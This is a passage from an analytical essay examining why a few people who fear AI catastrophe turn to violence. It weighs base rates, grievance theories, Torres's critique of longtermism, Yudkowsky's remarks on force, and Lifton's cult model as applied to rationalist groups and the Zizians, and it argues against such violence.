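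Still, part of her argument holds. Without hiding what they believe about the risk, speakers can avoid claiming more certainty than they have and say plainly that attacking people is wrong and would not make AI safer. It is harder to know whether this would have made any difference to Moreno-Gama, who according to his lawyer had himself been calling for peaceful measures.

### How little the belief predicts

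Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. If the poll was right, roughly 100 million of the country's about 260 million adults believed this, and almost none of them attacked anyone because of it. If expecting the end were enough to make people dangerous, violence would have been widespread long before anyone worried about AI.

The same sum can be done for AI. If one adult in 20 thinks AI is likely to destroy or disempower humanity, which is a deliberately low guess, that is 13 million people. Counting Moreno-Gama, the seven jailed Zizians and the two who died gives ten attackers, a deliberately generous figure that assumes all ten were guilty and acted out of fear of AI. Police who investigated everyone with the belief would then investigate about 1.3 million harmless people for each attacker. Even if nine out of every ten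 attackers had gone undetected, they would investigate about 130,000 harmless people for each one.

This doesn't show that the belief has no effect. The belief could make a person a hundred times more likely to attack an AI executive and still leave nearly every believer harmless, because such attacks are so rare. Moreno-Gama would probably not have gone to Altman's house if he had thought AI was harmless. A belief can therefore be an important part of why one person attacked, even though knowing that someone holds it barely helps predict whether they will attack.

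The rate also depends on which population the attackers are compared with. Most people who tell pollsters they fear AI seldom think about it. AI-risk communities, the loose networks of researchers, writers and campaigners who work to prevent a catastrophe, are far smaller. If they had 20,000 members and all ten attackers came from them, the rate would be one in 2,000, which is high enough to be worrying. But nine of the ten belonged to a single group whose members knew and influenced one another, so statistically they are closer to one event than to nine. The rate would depend almost entirely on whether that group's violence had anything to do with AI, and the known motives suggest that it had little.

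### Grievance as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that people are angry about what AI is already doing to them. Workers lose jobs or expect to lose them, and towns get data centers that strain the local grid while the profits go elsewhere. Governments use AI in policing, benefits decisions and war, and some families blame chatbots for a relative's death. It is often hard to say who made the harmful decision. For example, a claimant who loses benefits because of an algorithm may never find a person who chose that outcome. According to this account, people who can't identify a clear culprit direct their anger at whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a power substation.

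AI has spread faster than labour protections, courts and regulators can adapt, which adds to the risk of violence. These institutions take years to respond to a new technology, and people are more likely to resort to illegitimate means when they see no legitimate way to get relief. In England in 1811, skilled textile workers known as Luddites had no legitimate recourse against machines that were destroying their livelihoods, and they smashed nearly a thousand knitting frames in three months.

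In this account, fear of extinction is an unusual grievance because the harm hasn't happened yet. Its force depends on believing both that the catastrophe is coming and that no institution will stop it in time. Senate testimony and the companies' own publications give plenty of support to the first belief. The second could turn a worried citizen into an attacker, and he can arrive at it alone. Separating the two beliefs improves on Abrams's argument because it helps explain why so few of the many people who accept the warnings act on them violently. Most still think that voting, protest or research might work.

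The grievance account fits the Gibson shooting better than Abrams's account does. It also better fits some older anti-technology extremism, meaning support for violence against a technology, its makers or its infrastructure. Abrams's GNET article cites the scholar Mauro Lubrano, who found hostility to technology among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who want to destroy it for different reasons. She also distinguishes attackers whose only aim is to destroy a technology from movements that add complaints about technology to a wider cause.

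But the account also has trouble explaining why hardly any of the hundreds of millions of people with the grievances it describes have attacked anyone. Its defenders reply that grievance is only a necessary condition, which other pressures turn into violence in a few people. That is reasonable, but most of the population meets that condition, so it identifies attackers no better than belief in AI doom does. The idea of a missing culprit also explains little about the April cases. Gibson had publicly backed the data center, and Altman runs the company that Moreno-Gama allegedly wanted to burn down, so nobody had to search for a substitute.

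People can also apply the account to almost any angry act. Federal prosecutors allege that in the same month a worker named Chamel Abdulkarim set fire to a warehouse in Ontario, California, while filming himself complaining about his pay. The fire did an estimated $500 million of damage. It resembles what the account predicts from workers whom machines might replace, but Abdulkarim didn't mention AI, and low wages are enough to explain it.

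The two explanations differ most in the remedies they imply. Abrams wants calmer language. The grievance account gives more reason for regulation that people can see working and for ways to challenge automated decisions. It also implies that governments and companies may speed up the violence they fear if they treat opposition to AI in general as a security threat, because this confirms to opponents that peaceful routes are closed. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared anti-nuclear movements and similarly found that governments that talked to their opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. In 1977 French police killed one person and wounded more than a hundred at a protest against the Superphénix reactor, and parts of the movement afterwards turned to sabotage.

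None of this is a reason not to prosecute someone who throws a firebomb. The U.S. attorney in San Francisco said he would treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy. That judgment concerns one man's act. If the police instead watched everyone who campaigns against AI, they could lose useful information. They learned about Kirchner from other activists, who might have hesitated to call if they had expected to become suspects.

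## Does Lifton's pattern fit people who fear AI catastrophe?

In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 Truthdig article, the philosopher Émile Torres offered an explanation of how someone who fears AI comes to think that violence against its makers would be right, which neither apocalyptic talk nor grievance explains. Torres had promoted the study of human extinction for about a decade before turning against the movement around it. The article makes the strongest case for treating AI-risk communities as a possible source of apocalyptic violence. Torres doesn't mention Lifton, and no prominent writer seems to have applied Lifton's seven features to AI.

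### Torres's argument

Torres's main target is longtermism, the view that shaping the very distant future is among the most important things people can do. In the version Torres attacks, humanity spreads through space and builds computers that simulate trillions of happy digital people, a future with almost unlimited value. A believer who also judges actions only by their consequences would see nearly anything as justified if it made that future slightly more likely. Torres adds that the movement has charismatic leaders, naming the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Torres argues that when members of such a movement think their utopia is about to be lost, they "may resort to extreme measures" to save it.

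This is closer to Wessinger's explanation of Aum, as a group protecting a goal that was slipping away, than to Lifton's.

Torres's most striking evidence is the leaked minutes of an invitation-only workshop on AI safety, held in Berkeley in late 2022. One suggestion was to "be Ted Kaczynski", and another was "We kill all AI researchers." Torres admits that it isn't clear how serious the participants were, and one of the suggestions ended in "lol". Participants did note that such acts could harm AI governance, but it would have been more reassuring if they had also recorded a moral objection to murder.

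### Häggström's example in numbers

Torres's doubts began in 2018 with *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. Häggström imagines the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who he is or exactly where. Häggström asks whether the president should kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

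If only people now alive count, the strike would kill roughly 10,000 times as many people as it could be expected to save. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and the strike would kill about 84 million people.

Counting future people changes the result. One of Bostrom's more conservative estimates is that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future even if humanity never left Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them amounts to 10 billion expected lives, so the strike would save about 120 times as many lives as it takes. At the same odds, it saves more than it takes if the future holds more than 84 trillion people. Bostrom has also used a figure of 10<sup>54</sup> simulated lives, for which a far smaller chance would be enough.

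One reply is that nobody can estimate such chances. A president who hears "one in a million" can't rule out that the true figure is one in a billion, or zero. In *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, notes that philosophers have long worried about such sums under the name "Pascal's mugging", where a big enough promised reward can justify anything, however unlikely the reward is. He thinks longtermists can do without these sums. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies, such as arms control, could cut existential risk by 1 to 10 percent, which would be worth doing even without astronomical numbers.

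Others reply that some acts are wrong even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms. Belfield notes that the Germany example is an old objection to every theory that judges acts by their consequences, and that longtermists don't have to hold such a theory. Häggström himself concluded that some acts are never permissible, however much future value is at stake.

He also thought the strike would probably backfire, because destroying Germany could raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million. This objection holds even if you accept the arithmetic. If the strike removes a risk *p*, adds a new risk *q*, and *N* lives are at stake, its expected benefit is (*p* − *q*) × *N*, minus the people it kills. When *q* is larger than *p*, the strike looks worse the more lives are at stake. An attack on an AI executive raises the same problem. It could discredit the people campaigning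 for regulation and make companies more secretive, and the company would replace the executive. The number of lives at stake can't justify an attack if the attacker can't tell whether it would raise or lower the risk.

Longtermism probably matters less to the AI case than Torres suggests. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of killing everyone already expects 4 billion deaths among people now alive, so persuading them to ignore simulated people in distant galaxies would hardly change their reasoning. This is awkward for Belfield's reply, because the more likely someone thinks catastrophe is, the more their restraint depends on moral limits and on recognising that violence backfires.

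### Yudkowsky on force

In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He proposed an international treaty that states would enforce with military strikes if necessary, even at the risk of a "full nuclear exchange". He reasoned that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and AGI would not. Three days later someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", with room to spare. Torres takes 40,000 as a cautious minimum for such a population and calculates that Yudkowsky would accept more than 8 billion deaths.

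That reading treats an outer limit as something like a plan, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't support nuclear first strikes. But he was making the same kind of tradeoff as Häggström's president, and didn't seem troubled by it the way Häggström was.

Yudkowsky also insists that he has never "called for individual terrorism". Torres doubts how firm this position is, because of Yudkowsky's answer when asked whether he would have supported bombing the virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019. Yudkowsky put the chance that the laboratory had caused the pandemic at roughly 50 percent. If he could do it secretly, he wrote, "I probably do and then throw up a lot." He wouldn't do it publicly, because the loss of credibility on AGI would be too great.

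Supporting a treaty backed by force is consistent with opposing terrorism. Governments can negotiate a treaty in public, warn a country before they act, and let it avoid attack by complying, none of which a man with a firebomb does. The Wuhan answer was also about a hypothetical time machine, so it assumed knowledge that no real attacker has. Still, Torres has found a weakness. Yudkowsky's stated objection to bombing the laboratory openly was that people would see it, and an attacker who expected to go unseen could agree with him. A flat rule against killing people doesn't have this weakness. Activist groups tend to adopt flat rules. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, requires its protesters to be nonviolent, and Stop AI had the same requirement when it expelled Kirchner.

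### Preventing the end and forcing it

The comparison with Aum fails mainly because Aum wanted a catastrophe, which it believed would lead to a purified world, whereas people in AI-risk communities want to prevent one.

Many people who fear AI catastrophe hope for a transformed world. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology repairs a broken world, extends life and frees the mind from the body. But anyone who shares this dream expects it to come true if AI goes well, and an AI that killed everyone would end it. Even in Torres's account, utopia is a reason to prevent the disaster, whereas Asahara's followers saw the disaster as the way to reach it.

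Violence by people who fear AI would therefore be meant to prevent catastrophe, which makes it a case of what the folklorist Daniel Wojcik named avertive apocalypticism. Kaczynski is a better precedent for it than Asahara. Torres (2016) distinguished the two long before writing about AI cults, in *Agential Risks*, which classifies the kinds of people who might destroy civilization if they had the means. It places Asahara's group, Aum, among religious terrorists because it tried "to knock over the first domino of the apocalypse", and Kaczynski among ecoterrorists because he wanted to dismantle industrial society, with deaths as a side effect. A companion article, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), suggests that eco-anarchists like Kaczynski would avoid a weapon likely to kill everyone, since they want people to survive the collapse.

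It also affects the choice of victims. Aum could release sarin among commuters because it believed nearly everyone was supposed to die anyway. Killing commuters would not help someone trying to stop AI, who would instead attack the people and buildings that produce it, as Kaczynski did when he posted bombs to individuals and as Moreno-Gama allegedly did. This makes an attack on the scale Aum planned unlikely, though people who work at AI companies could still be targets. Häggström's example is a warning that preventive reasoning can also justify killing millions, but it involves a president with a nuclear arsenal.

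Kaczynski isn't an exact match either. He would have accepted nothing less than the collapse of industrial society, and he proposed a "wilderness religion" in its place. But many people who fear AI like technology and would welcome AI they thought was safe. A treaty or a convincing safety method could remove their reason for alarm.

Lifton's title suits preventive violence rather well. A review of the book in the *Cultic Studies Journal* noted that the title recalls the upside-down logic behind the bombing of villages in Vietnam. The people who bombed a village to save it did so because they thought something worse would happen otherwise, not because they hoped to purify it. Yudkowsky reasons about nuclear war in the same way.

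### Gurus, closed groups and the other features

The best evidence on the remaining features is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and overlaps heavily with AI-risk communities. The article draws on interviews with ten people connected to troubled groups on the community's edges. Some were Brennan's former partners or clients, which got them to talk openly but may have made Brennan more sympathetic than an outsider.

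The first feature of Lifton's pattern is a guru, and Watkins (2025) calls Yudkowsky one in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. Several people told Brennan that Yudkowsky's essays supply the raw material for a cult. But Brennan thinks he has little interest in running one, since he keeps away from community-building, discourages social isolation and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Watkins also notes that Yudkowsky has "dramatically" changed his mind over the years, which Asahara, as a supposedly perfect Buddha, could not admit to doing. Yudkowsky also can't give orders to the many researchers who share his fear but reject his conclusions.

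Aum also claimed absolute scientific truth, and it murdered the lawyer who checked one of its claims. Arguments about AI risk are public, and evidence can test parts of them. Researchers can examine whether a model deceives its users, and forecasters publish dated predictions that readers can later check. The central claim is harder to test, because no one would survive to confirm it if it were true, and believers can postpone the date if no catastrophe occurs. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the technological disasters that were supposed to end civilization and so far haven't. That record is a reason for some caution about the next prediction, but as the article also says, each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

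People in these communities are less free to disagree than it looks from outside. Torres describes how about ten members of effective altruism, a movement closely linked to longtermism, published a long critique anonymously in 2023 because they feared for their careers and funding. Losing a grant is far less serious than what happened to people who tried to leave Aum, but such fears mean that there is more disagreement than members publish.

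Lifton's features fit some small groups much better than they fit the wider communities. Leverage Research, an organization on the edge of the rationalist community, developed a theory meant to explain all of human psychology. Its researchers diagrammed one another's minds and held "debugging" sessions that could last six hours. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and over time many came to believe the occult was real. This is what Lifton called desymbolization, and the sessions resemble Aum's efforts to purify its members through technique. Yet the people Brennan interviewed said no one person was to blame at Leverage. In its worst research groups, everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator, and a trainer who broke people down in sessions was having panic attacks from her own sessions. The group fell apart in factional fights conducted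 through occult rituals, but nobody killed anyone. These features can evidently develop without a guru and without leading to murder.

Altruistic murder and aggressive numbing are harder to judge. People who fear AI have no doctrine like Asahara's that killing helps the victim, and one of them could claim at most that a killing would benefit everyone else. Simon Knutsson, another critic of longtermism whom Torres quotes, wrote in 2019 that some people in these circles had "an unusual tendency to think that killing and violence can be morally right". He described this tendency as principled and analytical. Moral philosophers also calmly discuss whether killing could be justified, so Knutsson's impression isn't much evidence of numbing. One of Brennan's interviewees had a more practical worry, that people can use "something, something dead babies" to justify an awful lot.

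The Zizians come closer to Lifton's pattern. According to Brennan, the main sign that someone had joined was disappearing from the internet for a few months. A person familiar with the group said its story made members feel that they mattered and that every action had great meaning, but also made them obsess over whether they were bad people. On this account, members lost their sense of scale, so that a gunfight with police felt no more unusual than an argument about who washed the dishes. This sounds much like numbing, though it came from an inflated sense of importance rather than the shared ordeals that produced it in Aum.

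Lifton's account of leadership fits the Zizians less well. In Aum, he found disciples who merged with their guru. By contrast, Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering the landlord Curtis Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading LaSota's blog. The group also didn't pursue weapons of mass destruction, and the wider AI-risk communities campaign against the technology they think could become such a weapon.

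Brennan's interviewees also said the Zizians allegedly attacked people because they held an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to make choices, under which they should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for it seriously for years before anyone was hurt. This explains why the victims included a landlord and a border agent, which fear of AI can't explain. Brennan calls any account of the group speculative, because there are no former members to interview. If this one is right, belief did drive the violence, but it was a belief about how to respond to threats. Fear of AI may have contributed by leaving members convinced that the fate of the world depended on how they behaved.

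Brennan looks at a similar group that turned out well, which Lifton's book does not do. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, a shared house for young rationalists. He got himself out of bed by telling himself that the future of the observable universe depended on it. He learned to program, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety. His beliefs about the stakes were as grand as anyone's at Leverage. Brennan thinks that groups stay healthy when they work on something outside themselves that can visibly succeed or fail, and go wrong when members spend long days analysing one another in isolation. Ten interviews can't establish this, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interesting to read about. But Brennan's explanation fits what happened to Blume, while a theory based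 on belief alone does not.

### Lifton's own warnings

Lifton spent much of his life telling people that humanity might destroy itself. He was active in the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, whose international body won the Nobel Peace Prize. He recalled in the interview by Lifton and colleagues that the doctors told audiences they would like to patch people up after a nuclear war, but there would be no medical facilities, "and, besides, you'll be dead, and we'll be dead." Abrams would presumably count this as apocalyptic rhetoric, but Lifton called it "factual truth-telling". He thought the "imagery of extinction" spread by such campaigns might have done more than deterrence to prevent the use of nuclear weapons since Nagasaki.

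Lifton extended this concern to climate change, the subject of his 2017 book *The Climate Swerve*. In a study he did with the historian Charles Strozier on the nuclear threat, he found that people mentioned nuclear weapons and the climate almost in the same sentence. He concluded that people confront apocalyptic dangers in a single area of the mind, but he didn't think this made the dangers imaginary.

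Lifton particularly admired the scientists who helped build the atomic bomb and then warned the world about it, many of them through the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He called them "prophetic survivors". AI researchers who now warn about their own work resemble them in some ways. But the atomic scientists spoke after the bomb had destroyed two cities, and Lifton had interviewed survivors, while no AI catastrophe has happened. His respect for people who warned of nuclear war is therefore no evidence that warnings about AI are correct, but it does mean that he didn't regard fear of a man-made end as a symptom and would have wanted to know whether the facts supported it.

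Lifton would probably have objected more to Yudkowsky's remedy. Yudkowsky thought governments should be willing to risk a nuclear "exchange." Lifton dismissed talk of such an "exchange" as a form of nuclearism, and he saw only "criminality" in using weapons that could end humanity.
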